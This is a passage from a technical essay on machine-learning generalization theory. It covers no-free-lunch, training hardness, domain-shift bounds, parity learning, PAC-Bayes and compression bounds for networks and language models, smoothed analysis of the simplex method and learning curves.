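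Goldblum and colleagues reply that real data are very different from a uniform draw. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. Nearly all strings are incompressible. At most a fraction $2^{1-k}$ of them can be shortened by $k$ bits or more, so fewer than one in $10^{29}$ can be shortened by 100 bits.

Real labels can be shortened by far more than that. Goldblum and colleagues showed this by using trained networks as compression programs. If a network gives the correct label a probability $p$, storing that label takes about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, and the total also includes the size of the compressed network. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common categories, so storing a label directly takes 3.3 bits. The compressed labels and network together took much less space than storing every label directly, which rules out a uniform draw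 with extremely high confidence.

They also reshaped tables of advertising clicks and airline delays into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks did well enough that a compression-based generalization bound could account for most of their accuracy on these tables. Language models with random, untrained weights also assigned higher probability to simple continuations of number sequences. So the networks have an inductive bias towards simple patterns that is useful well outside the domain they were built for.

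This is an empirical reply, and it leaves Wolpert's point about a priori reasoning untouched. Low complexity isn't sufficient for learning either, since a parity rule has a very short description and gradient descent still misses it, as shown below. But it does identify the assumption that broke the practical inference, which was the counting measure on labelings. (The textbook version of the theorem, by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, is a worst-case claim instead: for every learner there is some task on which it does badly and another learner succeeds.)

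### Hardness of training

The next theorem is about the difficulty of finding weights that fit the training data, regardless of how they perform on new data. Blum and Rivest's *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988) considers a network with $n$ yes-or-no inputs, two hidden nodes and one output node. Each node adds up its weighted inputs and outputs +1 or −1 depending on whether the sum passes a threshold. The paper proves that deciding whether any choice of weights fits every example in a labelled list is NP-complete. This means that a fast method for deciding it would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems, including the travelling salesman problem. Nobody knows such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

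Their proof turns another NP-complete problem, set splitting, into a training set. Set splitting means dividing some items into two sides so that no group from a given list lies wholly on one side. Each item becomes a negative example with only its own input switched on. Each group becomes a positive example with the inputs of all its members switched on. The example with every input off is also positive.

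Each hidden node makes one flat cut through the space of inputs. To fit the data, the two cuts must remove every negative example and no positive one, and the items removed by each cut form one side of the division. If a side contained a whole group, the cut that removed each member separately would also remove the positive example with all the members switched on, because their weights add up. The network can therefore fit the data if and only if a valid division exists. Six further examples rule out the other ways the output node might combine the cuts.

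Earlier work by Stephen Judd had shown that, for some larger and more irregular networks, even getting two thirds of the examples right is NP-complete. Back-propagation was running very slowly in practice, and Blum and Rivest took their result as further support for the view that training is intrinsically difficult. They wrote that methods which see one example at a time, as back-propagation does, were also likely to run slowly. (Recent proofs that human-level AI is intractable rely on worst-case hardness as well.)

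Gradient descent now routinely trains networks with billions of weights. It fit even the random labels in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, so simple patterns in natural labels can't be the only reason training is easy.

Two assumptions of the theorem do not match this practice. The training set is built to encode a hard puzzle, and the network has a fixed size that may be only just large enough, with $2n + 5$ parameters for a training set whose size also grows in proportion to $n$. When a network has far more parameters than examples, it is usually easy to tell whether some setting fits, because the answer is usually yes.

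Blum and Rivest themselves gave an example in which a larger model is easier to train. They looked at a variant with three-valued inputs, in which the output depends on whether exactly one of the two hidden nodes is on. Training that network is still NP-complete. But exactly one of two scores is positive when their product is negative, and the product of two linear scores is a quadratic function of the inputs. A single node that also receives the products of all pairs of inputs, about $n^2$ inputs in total, can therefore compute the same function, and linear programming trains it quickly. They said their result left open whether a different network and encoding would make a hard training problem easy.

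The worst-case result has since become stronger. Abrahamsen and colleagues showed in *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete* that getting a network's total error below a given threshold is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Most theorists expect this decision problem to be harder than any NP-complete problem.

Theory can now explain part of why gradient descent succeeds anyway. Suppose a network is so wide that its outputs change almost linearly as the weights move a short distance from their starting values. Let $r$ be the list of its errors on the training examples. With squared error, one step of size $\eta$ changes the errors to approximately

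$$r_{\text{next}} = (I - \eta K)\, r,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and each entry of $K$ measures how much a step that corrects one example also changes the output on another. If the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $K$ is positive and the step is small enough, the errors shrink by a factor of at least $1 - \eta\lambda$ each time. When $\eta\lambda$ is 0.01, for instance, 1,000 steps reduce them to less than a twenty-thousandth of their original size. Around 2018, several groups of theorists proved that sufficiently wide networks stay in this nearly linear regime until they fit the data.

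The proofs usually require much wider networks than people use. At that width the hidden units barely change during training, whereas in real networks they learn new features. The argument also holds for random labels, so it explains why training reaches low training error but not why the trained network does well on new data.

### Changes in the data

The theorems in the earlier sections assume that new examples come from the same data distribution as the training set. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, dropped this assumption. Write $L_{\text{old}}(h)$ for the error of a classifier on the original distribution and $L_{\text{new}}(h)$ for its error on another one. Apart from a term for sampling error, their bound is

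$$L_{\text{new}}(h) \;\le\; L_{\text{old}}(h) + D + \lambda.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of old and new error that any single hypothesis in the class achieves. If no hypothesis does well on both distributions, training on one can't be expected to help with the other. $D$ is the distance between the two distributions, defined as the largest difference, over all pairs of hypotheses in the class, between how often the pair disagrees on old inputs and how often it disagrees on new ones. If some pair disagrees on 1% of old inputs and 30% of new ones, $D$ is at least 0.29, even if training would never produce either hypothesis.

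This already improved on a cruder bound, which uses the largest difference in probability over all measurable sets of inputs. Ben-David and colleagues call that measure overly strict, and nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples. Their $D$ includes only differences that the hypothesis class can detect, and one can estimate it without labels from the new distribution.

The improvement disappears for large networks. A class that can fit arbitrary labels on the combined sample contains two functions that agree on every old example and disagree on every new one. The estimate of $D$ is then 1, its maximum, so the bound is vacuous. Someone who read the bound as a forecast would conclude that accuracy on new data could be almost anything unless the distributions are very close.

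In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the original procedures for collecting CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as closely as they could, and tested a decade's worth of existing classifiers on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. In percentages, the new accuracy was close to $1.69 \times \text{old} - 72.7$ on CIFAR-10 and $1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2$ on ImageNet. For a network that scored 95.9% on the old CIFAR-10 test set, the formula gives 89.4%, and the network actually scored 89.7%.

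*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to more than 3,000 trained models and many other changes in the data. The paper rescaled accuracies with the probit function, which converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations, and fitted straight lines to the results. An $R^2$ of 1 would mean that accuracy on the old data predicts accuracy on the new data perfectly.

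| Old data | New data | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A re-collected version, CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | A re-collected version, ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Photographs from other cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

Logistic regression and nearest-neighbour methods fell on the same CIFAR-10 line as deep networks. Changing the amount of training data or the length of training only moved a model along the line. Miller and colleagues point out that a bound based on distance can make accuracy on the new data predictable only if it guarantees that this accuracy is close to accuracy on the old data. In their results, accuracy on the new data was considerably lower but still highly predictable.

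They also give a simple model in which the pattern can be derived. The two classes are round clouds of points centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with spread $\sigma$, and a linear classifier separates them along a direction $\hat\theta$ of length 1. The change in the data multiplies the centres by $\alpha$ and the spread by $\gamma$, and pushes the centres apart by an extra amount $\beta$ in some direction $\Delta$, also of length 1. Then

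$$\text{probit(new accuracy)} = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\text{probit(old accuracy)} + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,(\hat\theta\cdot\Delta).$$

The first term is a straight line. The second depends on how closely the push lines up with the classifier. If $\Delta$ is random and the inputs have $d$ dimensions, $\hat\theta\cdot\Delta$ is typically about $1/\sqrt d$ in size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so this is about 0.018 and all classifiers stay close to the line. An adversary who knew the classifier could choose $\Delta$ to make the product −1, which is about 55 times as large. A worst-case bound has to allow for that adversary, but people who re-collect a test set aren't trying to defeat any particular classifier.

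But the regularity has exceptions. Models that were 95% accurate on breast tissue slides from the hospitals in their training data scored between 50%, the rate for guessing, and 95% on slides from a new hospital. Adding ordinary Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images reduced $R^2$ to 0.44, but $R^2$ rose to 0.93 when Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the images.

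*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) extends the regularity to language models. It compared over 6,000 training checkpoints and found that a model's loss on one body of text predicts its loss on other text and on test questions, along a smooth curve. The curve moved substantially when the training text changed, but hardly at all when a transformer was replaced with Mamba, a quite different architecture.

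Other recent studies have found cases where the relation fails, most of them involving spurious features, which go with the label in the old data but not in the new. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, trained text classifiers on documents from two sources. Positive labels were four times as common in one source as in the other, and in the new data this ratio was reversed. Accuracy on the worst-served group in the old data did not reliably predict the same measure in the new data. However, the comparison covers only five runs per dataset, all with the same method, so there was little variation that could reveal a trend. The size of the change in the data was a good predictor, with $R^2$ between 0.86 and 0.97 on the three main datasets.

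The relation can even reverse. The 2024 paper *Accuracy on the wrong line* combined spurious features with wrong labels in the training set. Among models that fitted the wrong labels, those that did better on old data did worse on new data. In the satellite-image experiment, stopping training early restored the usual relation.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for subsets on which better models do worse. Among 71,433 chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between models' accuracy on the old data and on the new was 0.86 overall, but they found 55,000 images on which it was −0.60. On a set of drawings and photographs, they found a clear reversal in only about 6% of the images. Random subsets kept the positive relation. The search looks for the least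 favourable subset, much like the adversary in Miller and colleagues' model, but the reversal also appeared in models that were not used in the search, so it is not just an accident of fitting.

So the inference from the bound failed for many ordinary changes and was about right for some others. The bound can't be used to distinguish these cases, because the estimate of $D$ for a large network is 1 in both. The outcome depends on whether the change affects features that the model relies on. *From Approximation to Emergence* accordingly describes the role of theory as making such assumptions explicit, not guaranteeing performance on arbitrary new distributions.

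### Parities, where the forecast came true

A parity rule labels an input +1 if an even number of the bits in a hidden subset are on, and −1 otherwise. With $n$ bits there are $2^n$ possible subsets, but a few more than $n$ random examples are normally enough to identify the right one, because each example gives a linear equation in the unknown subset and a computer can solve the equations by Gaussian elimination.

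Gradient descent does not solve equations. It relies on averages over examples, and for parities these averages contain almost no information. Let $\chi_S(x)$ be the label of input $x$ under the subset $S$, and let $g(x)$ be the rate at which the network's output changes with one of its weights. With squared error, the gradient for that weight depends on $S$ only through the average of $\chi_S(x)\,g(x)$ over all inputs. Any two different parity rules are uncorrelated, and it follows that

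$$\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_S \big(\mathbb{E}[\chi_S(x)\,g(x)]\big)^2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[g(x)^2]}{2^n}.$$

For a typical subset, then, the useful part of the gradient is smaller than $g$ by a factor of about $2^{n/2}$, which is about 33,000 for 30 bits. The random error in an average over $B$ examples shrinks only as $1/\sqrt B$, so detecting the useful part would take about a billion examples per step. With 100 bits it would take about $10^{30}$. Every step has this problem, whatever the architecture, until the weights contain some information about $S$.

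In the 1990s, Michael Kearns proved a general version for all methods that learn only from such noisy averages. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah tried the experiment with neural networks in 2017. Once the inputs reached about 30 bits, their networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training.

The theory also fits easier cases. If the hidden subset contains only three of the 50 bits, there are 19,600 candidates instead of $2^{50}$, and the signal is smaller than $g$ by a factor of only about 140. Networks do learn parities of that kind. The bound assumes some noise or rounding in the gradients, and it doesn't apply if the training data include the intermediate steps of the calculation.

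The parity result and the no-free-lunch theorem both average over targets, so the distinction between average-case and worst-case theorems doesn't explain why the parity result succeeded and the others failed. The two theorems average over different kinds of targets. Nobody trains networks on uniformly random labelings of photographs and expects them to do well on new ones, whereas the 2017 experimenters did draw their parity rules at random. The parity bound also applies to gradient descent, the method people use, and holds for large networks as well as small ones. Blum and Rivest's theorem covers every training method, but only for a small fixed network and the hardest training sets.

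### Whether the examples were selected

Theorems that misled people are easy to list, because surprising failures attract more attention than correct predictions. Recht and colleagues relied on a correct prediction without drawing attention to it. For a fixed classifier and 10,000 test images, chance moves the measured accuracy by at most about one point either way, at 95% confidence. This holds for every data distribution, and it let them rule out chance as the cause of an 11-point drop. Modern encryption also depends on hardness results of a sort, since a cipher would be useless if anyone could learn to imitate it from examples of its inputs and outputs.

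People keep using gradient descent on the tasks where it works and find other methods for the rest, so the problems on which it routinely succeeds are also a selected set. The regular relation between accuracy on old and new data may likewise come partly from which benchmarks people happened to build. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derived conditions under which a change in the data exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, and found that most of the leading test sets do not appear to meet them.

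Nobody has taken a representative sample of learning-theory results and checked how often the forecasts people drew from them came true, so the cases here do not give a failure rate for the next theorem. They do show that one can often check beforehand whether a theorem's assumptions fit the situation, as anyone could have done for parities by comparing them with the planned experiment.

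## The defence: classical bounds work when the right one is used

Some theorists think that learning theory already had suitable theorems and that its critics were looking at the wrong ones. Wilson (2025) makes the fullest case for this in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. Wilson agrees that the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail for large networks, because they measure how much a whole hypothesis class can fit. But other long-standing bounds depend on which hypotheses are likely, and Wilson argues that these describe networks well enough that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did".

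### A bound weighted by a prior

These bounds come from dividing $\delta$, the accepted chance of failure, unequally among the hypotheses. Before seeing the data, give each hypothesis $h$ a weight $P(h)$, with all the weights adding up to at most 1, and a share $P(h)\,\delta$ of the total. Putting this share in place of the equal share $\delta/|H|$ in the finite-class derivation shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every hypothesis satisfies

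$$L(h) - \hat L(h) \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If $P(h) = 1/|H|$ for every hypothesis, the bound reduces to the old formula. The class can also be countably infinite, and a hypothesis with a large weight gets a good bound however many others there are. Theorists call $P$ a prior, but it doesn't have to reflect anyone's beliefs. If $P$ is badly chosen, the bound is loose but still holds.

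File size is a convenient way to set the weights. If the compression format is fixed in advance and no file in it is the beginning of another, a hypothesis that takes $b$ bits can be given the weight $P(h) = 2^{-b}$, and these weights never add up to more than 1. For a network that compresses to 5,000 bits, $\ln(1/P(h))$ is about 3,466. With $n = 60{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is then 0.17, compared with 13.6 for a network of a million weights stored at 32 bits each. The bound for the million-weight network falls below 1 only if the network compresses to less than about 173,000 bits, or about a sixth of a bit per weight.

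Wilson's recipe is to train a network by any method, measure its training error, compress it, and put the file size into the formula. Nobody can compute the shortest possible description, but any actual file gives an upper limit on it. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Sanae Lotfi and co-authors, who proved in this way, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of weights has an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 90%.

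### PAC-Bayes and the first useful numbers

The exact weights of a trained network contain a lot of detail that hardly affects its predictions. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid paying for that detail by bounding the average error of a distribution $Q$ over networks. In place of $\ln(1/P(h))$ they have the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, the average of $\ln(Q/P)$ over networks drawn from $Q$. It is small when $Q$ is broad and lies where $P$ puts much of its weight. In a simplified form, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

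$$L(Q) \le \hat L(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}.$$

If $Q$ puts all its weight on one network, the divergence is just $\ln(1/P(h))$ and the result is nearly the same as before.

Dziugaite and Roy applied a sharper version of this formula to their digit classifiers. Their prior was a normal distribution centred on the random initial weights. After ordinary training, they ran a second round of gradient descent that adjusted a mean and a variance for every weight to minimize the bound. This produced a randomized network that draws fresh weights for each prediction.

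| Network and labels | Weights | KL divergence | Test error, randomized network | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 600 units, true labels | 471,000 | 5,144 | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Two hidden layers of 1,200 units, true labels | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| One hidden layer of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 50.3% | 135.2% |

A divergence of 5,144 is about 7,400 bits, or 0.016 bits per weight. The larger network has five times as many weights, but its bound is only six points higher. Both bounds are well below the 50% expected from guessing, though they are about five or six times the actual error. They also apply to the randomized networks, not to the original ones, whose test errors were 1.8% and 1.5%. Wilson correctly replies that the prior-weighted bound covers ordinary networks directly, but that bound grows with every bit needed to store the weights.

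### Fitting noise and still generalizing

Zhang and colleagues had asked for a formal measure that takes different values for true and random labels, and compressed size is one. For nearly all sets of $n$ coin-toss labels, a function that reproduces them needs a description of about $n$ bits. The prior-weighted bound is then about $\sqrt{\ln 2/2}$, or 0.59, which is worse than the 0.5 error rate of guessing. So the bound is correctly vacuous for a network that has only memorized, but can be small for the same architecture when the labels follow a simple rule.

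Wilson says such a network has a "soft inductive bias", meaning that it can represent almost anything but tends toward simple solutions. He illustrates this with a high-degree polynomial and a penalty of $\gamma^j w_j^2$ on the coefficient of $x^j$, with $\gamma > 1$. If $\gamma = 2$, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty when it is on $x$ but 1,024 when it is on $x^{10}$. When the data lie on a straight line, the fit with the lowest penalty is that line. When the data are pure noise, the polynomial uses its higher terms and fits the noise. In tests on three regression problems, a 15th-degree polynomial with this kind of penalty did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalized 15th-degree polynomial at every training set size. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical model from before the deep learning era, reproduces the results of the experiment with partly random labels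 on CIFAR-10.

Benign overfitting means fitting noisy training labels exactly and still predicting almost as well as possible. The bounds describe it only loosely, though Wilson counts it among the phenomena they describe. Suppose a rule with two possible labels takes 5,000 bits, and someone flips a random 10% of 60,000 training labels. A network that fits them all also has to store which labels are wrong, which takes about 28,000 more bits and raises the bound from 0.17 to 0.44. Every memorized exception raises the bound, even though the exceptions do little harm in benign overfitting. Similarly, the classifier in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example stores all the training noise, so its prior-weighted bound is vacuous even though it generalizes.

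Linear regression better explains why the noise does little harm. Suppose the inputs have $k$ strong directions, which carry the signal, and $D$ weak ones of equal strength, and the learner picks the smallest weights that fit all $n$ examples. Leaving out constants, the noise raises the error above the lowest achievable by a fraction of about $k/n + n/D$. With $k = 10$, $n = 1{,}000$ and $D = 100{,}000$, that is 2%. The learner spreads the noise over so many weak directions that it barely affects predictions on new inputs.

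### Double descent

As the number of parameters increases, test error often falls, rises to a peak near the point where the model first fits all its training examples, and then falls again. This pattern, called double descent, became widely known in 2019, though Wilson traces it to 1989 work by Manfred Opper and colleagues.

In a linear model with as many weights as examples, normally only one setting of the weights fits the data, and it has to fit the noise too, even if that takes extreme weights. With more weights than examples, infinitely many settings fit, and the smallest of them spreads the signal over many weights. Wilson measures this with the effective dimension, $\sum_i \lambda_i/(\lambda_i + \alpha)$, where each $\lambda_i$ is the curvature of the training loss in one direction and $\alpha$ is a constant. A direction that the data determine firmly adds almost 1 to the sum, and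 a flat direction adds almost 0. In a linear model, and in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the effective dimension rose until the test loss peaked, then fell along with it.

Compression bounds can follow the second descent, because the larger networks reach about the same training error and compress to smaller files. As Wilson says, why larger networks compress better is still an open question.

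### Uniform convergence for a stand-in

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied directly to Nagarajan and Kolter. They compare the learned predictor $h$ with a stand-in $Q$, which may be randomized, and split the gap into three parts:

$$L(h) - \hat L(h) = [L(h) - L(Q)] + [L(Q) - \hat L(Q)] + [\hat L(Q) - \hat L(h)].$$

Uniform convergence now has to deal only with the middle part, which is the stand-in's own gap.

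In one of their examples, each input is a string of bits, labelled by whether at most half of them are on. The learner is right on every input except the exact opposites of its training inputs. With 100 bits and 1,000 training inputs, it almost never errs on new data, but it is wrong on every input in a sample made of those opposites, so uniform convergence fails. The stand-in is the same learner, except that the first $k$ bits of every training input are redrawn at random for each prediction. It has the same average test error but no longer fails on the opposites. For $k = 20$, their theorem limits the original learner's expected gap to about 1.4%.

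For linear regression, Negrea and colleagues replace the trained predictor with a surrogate, the smallest-weight solution fitted to noiseless labels, and derive a risk bound much like the known results on benign overfitting. They also prove that no class likely to contain the trained predictor has a useful uniform bound. They therefore accept Nagarajan and Kolter's conclusion about that predictor and keep uniform convergence as one step in a longer proof. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that such results need a surrogate predictor or a restricted problem. Building the surrogate also takes knowledge that people rarely have, such as the noiseless labels.

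### Bounds for language models

A language model's usual loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. This loss has no upper limit, and the tokens in a document are not independent. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) capped the loss by mixing a little uniform guessing into each prediction, and treated whole documents as the independent examples. They obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, with up to nearly a billion weights. But because there are far fewer documents than weights, they had to compress the models so heavily that the models generated poor text.

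Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens as data points instead, using inequalities that allow each token to depend on the ones before it. This gave them many more data points, so they needed much less compression, and their bounds covered models as large as LLaMA2-70B.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to get a tighter bound. The main term is $C \ln V$, where $V$ is the number of possible tokens and $C$ is the compressed size of the model divided by the number of training tokens. A model trained with the most efficient use of computing power uses about 20 tokens per weight, so at 3 bits per weight $C$ is about 0.1. With 50,000 possible tokens, all the terms add about 1.8 to the training loss. The training loss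 is about 2, so the bound guarantees a loss of at most about 3.8, compared with 11 for guessing. A loss of 2 corresponds to choosing among 7 equally likely tokens, and 3.8 to choosing among 45.

On the Pythia family of open models, the bounds improved as the models grew. The bounds cover a compressed and slightly smoothed version of each model, and only its next-token predictions in contexts from the training text, not the quality of whole passages. Non-vacuous bounds are also easier to get for these language models than for image networks, because the language models had 20 training examples per weight, while Dziugaite and Roy's largest network had 43 weights per example.

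Results from 2026 are mixed. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 13.60 bits per token for Gemma-2B, where guessing gives 17.97, and 14.84 for GPT-2 Small, where guessing gives 15.62. (The 3.8 above is about 5.5 bits.) *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports upper bounds of 8.8% to 9.4% on the error rates of convolutional networks on MNIST. These bounds are much better than those of 2017, but the measured error was only 0.8% to 1.0%.

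### How much the prior explains

One can accept all these numbers and still object that the choice of prior explains the results. Take the choice of a prompt for a language model. If a prior gives equal probability to all 20-token prompts from a vocabulary of 50,000, then $\ln(1/P)$ is 216, and with 100 examples the bound is 1.05, which is vacuous. A prior that favours ordinary English, with $\ln(1/P)$ at about 3 per token, would lower the bound to 0.56. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) makes the general point that uninformative priors can give vacuous bounds for prompts, especially when examples are few.

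Wilson replies that the bound holds whether or not the prior is realistic. That makes the bound valid, but it doesn't explain why real networks generalize. The theorem would also hold for a file format that gave the shortest files to absurd functions, but it would then be useless for real networks. The ordinary format works because training on real data produces functions with short descriptions, which the theorem doesn't imply. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own analysis, which uses the training curve to show that a model's complexity is low but "falls short of explaining why". Wilson supplies an explanation by citing experimental evidence that networks and natural data both favour simple patterns. The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that classical bounds alone explain generalization, but it doesn't undermine the bounds themselves.

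### Whether the bounds predict anything

A compression bound can only be computed after the network is trained, so nobody could have used one to predict that large networks would work on photographs. The mathematics dates from the 1990s or earlier, but the bounds Dziugaite and Roy computed in 2017 were, to their knowledge, the first non-vacuous ones for networks with more weights than training examples. Wilson's "it never did" is a fair description of the theorems, but it overstates what anyone knew in 2016.

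However, one can compute the bounds without any test data, so they do more than restate a test score. They can also support forecasts. Finzi and colleagues estimated from training curves that the information in a model grows roughly as the square root of the size of its training set. If that continues, the gap between training and test loss should keep shrinking as models grow, which experiments could disprove. The bounds don't reliably rank networks, though. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* cites a large comparison from 2020 in which many of the complexity measures used in bounds got the order backwards. So the objection holds for the original success of deep learning but not for every later use of the bounds.

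### Limits on how tight a bound can be

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) defines a bound as uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every data distribution. The paper proves that no bound computed only from the hypothesis class, the training set and the learned function can be uniformly tight when the class's VC dimension is at least twice the number of training examples.

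Suppose we label $d$ inputs that the class shatters by coin toss, train on half of them, and get a function $h$ that fits the training labels. The algorithm may always output $h$ when it fits, and $h$ may happen to be the true labelling, so its error is zero. Or the algorithm may have picked $h$ at random from all the functions that fit, in which case $h$ is wrong on about half of the unseen inputs and its error over all $d$ inputs is about 1/4. The data and the function are the same in both cases, so any estimate of the error based on them is off by at least about 1/8 in one of the cases.

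Knowing the algorithm doesn't fully solve the problem. An algorithm with a strong inductive bias outputs one of its preferred functions whenever one fits the data. It does well if the true function is among them and badly if the true function is another that fits the same examples, and it may be impossible to tell which is the case from the training set. For one family of linear rules with 11 possible labels, Gastpar and colleagues show that any estimate of such an algorithm's error can be off by 0.45 or more with a probability above 0.4.

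This does not refute Wilson. The first proof uses randomly labelled inputs, much as the no-free-lunch theorem does, but a compression bound only has to be small for the simple functions that training finds on real data. Gastpar and colleagues say one could reasonably regard uniform tightness as unimportant. But their result does rule out a bound that is tight for large networks without any assumption about the data or the algorithm. They recommend that anyone who proposes a tight bound for large networks state its assumptions explicitly.

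## The alternative: average-case theory and what training tends to find

Researchers need a theory of what usually happens if they want to predict what training will produce rather than bound the error of a finished network. Computer scientists needed such a theory decades ago for the simplex algorithm, which is slow in the worst case but fast in practice.

### The precedent of the simplex algorithm

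A linear program is the problem of finding the largest value of a linear function, such as profit, under linear constraints, such as limits on labour and materials. The constraints enclose a many-sided solid, and if a best value exists, it occurs at a corner. The simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947, starts at one corner and moves along edges to better corners until no neighbouring corner is better. On practical problems, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the problem's size.

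In 1972, Victor Klee and George Minty published problems on which the simplex algorithm takes exponentially many steps. The feasible solutions to each problem form a slightly squashed cube. In two dimensions, its corners are (0, 0), (1, 0.25), (1, 0.75) and (0, 1), and the goal is to make the second coordinate as large as possible. The algorithm can visit all four corners in that order, even though an edge joins the first directly to the last. Each extra dimension doubles the number of corners on the route, because the route goes through one copy of the smaller solid and then backwards through another copy above it. With 1,000 variables, the route has about $10^{301}$ corners.

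In the 1970s and 1980s, Karl Heinz Borgwardt, Stephen Smale and others proved that the simplex method takes polynomial time on average for random linear programs. This means that the average time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. But the linear programs that businesses solve look nothing like random ones. *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* (Spielman and Teng, 2001) quotes the mathematician Alan Edelman's warning against confusing a random matrix with a "typical" one.

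Their own method combines the worst case with an average. An adversary picks any linear program $x$, and then random noise $g$ of relative size $\sigma$ slightly changes its numbers. If $T$ is the running time, the smoothed running time is

$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_g\big[T(x + \sigma g)\big].$$

An algorithm's smoothed running time is its expected running time after random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to the input, maximized over all inputs. It equals the worst-case running time when there is no noise and approaches the average-case running time when the noise overwhelms the input. Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method has a smoothed running time polynomial in the size of the problem and $1/\sigma$. For that version, slow problems are rare even close to the worst one.

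The theorem is better at explaining how the number of steps grows than at predicting the number itself. For $d$ variables and $n$ constraints, the original bound grew like $\sigma^{-30}d^{55}n^{86}$. With $\sigma = 0.01$, 1,000 variables and 2,000 constraints, that is about $10^{509}$ steps, far more than the length of Klee and Minty's route. *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025) reduced the bound for the same case to about $6 \times 10^{10}$ steps, leaving out constants. In practice, a few thousand steps are typical.

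The noise may also be unrealistic. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that fewer than 0.1% of the entries in most practical linear programs are non-zero, whereas the noise makes all of them non-zero. If the noise affects only the non-zero entries, one well-known version of the algorithm still takes exponential time on Klee and Minty's cube. Real coefficients may also depend on one another. In one industrial problem, independent changes of 0.1% to a constraint's coefficients made the old solution violate that constraint by 150% on average.

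Bach and colleagues therefore propose studying the software and its typical inputs before choosing the assumptions for a proof. They again derive a polynomial running time, using features common to real solvers, such as small tolerances for violated constraints.

### Learning curves from statistical physics

Physicists have long predicted the bulk behaviour of materials without following each particle. In the 1980s, Elizabeth Gardner and others applied the same methods to neural networks. In a standard problem, a "teacher" classifier with $d$ weights labels $n$ random inputs, and a "student" of the same form picks its weights at random from all the settings that fit those labels. As $n$ and $d$ grow together, the student's test error converges to a value that depends only on the ratio $n/d$.

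For a linear classifier with $d$ weights and many more training examples, $n$, the error is about $0.625\,d/n$. With ten examples per weight, the error is about 6%, while the VC bound on the gap is 0.81. The physicists' figure is lower because it describes a typical student on one specified kind of data, and it may be wrong for other kinds.

Later work brought in the structure of the data. Kernel regression, a linear model on transformed inputs, learns some patterns much faster than others. The kernel and the data distribution together determine a list of independent patterns with strengths $\lambda_i$. Since 2020, several groups have derived the average learning curve. For noiseless labels and a model that fits them exactly, one first finds the number $\kappa$ that satisfies

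$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \kappa} = n.$$

Each term of this sum, written $L_i$, is the share of pattern $i$ that the model learns from $n$ examples. If the true function contains pattern $i$ with size $v_i$, the expected squared error is

$$\frac{n}{n - \sum_i L_i^2}\;\sum_i (1-L_i)^2\, v_i^2.$$

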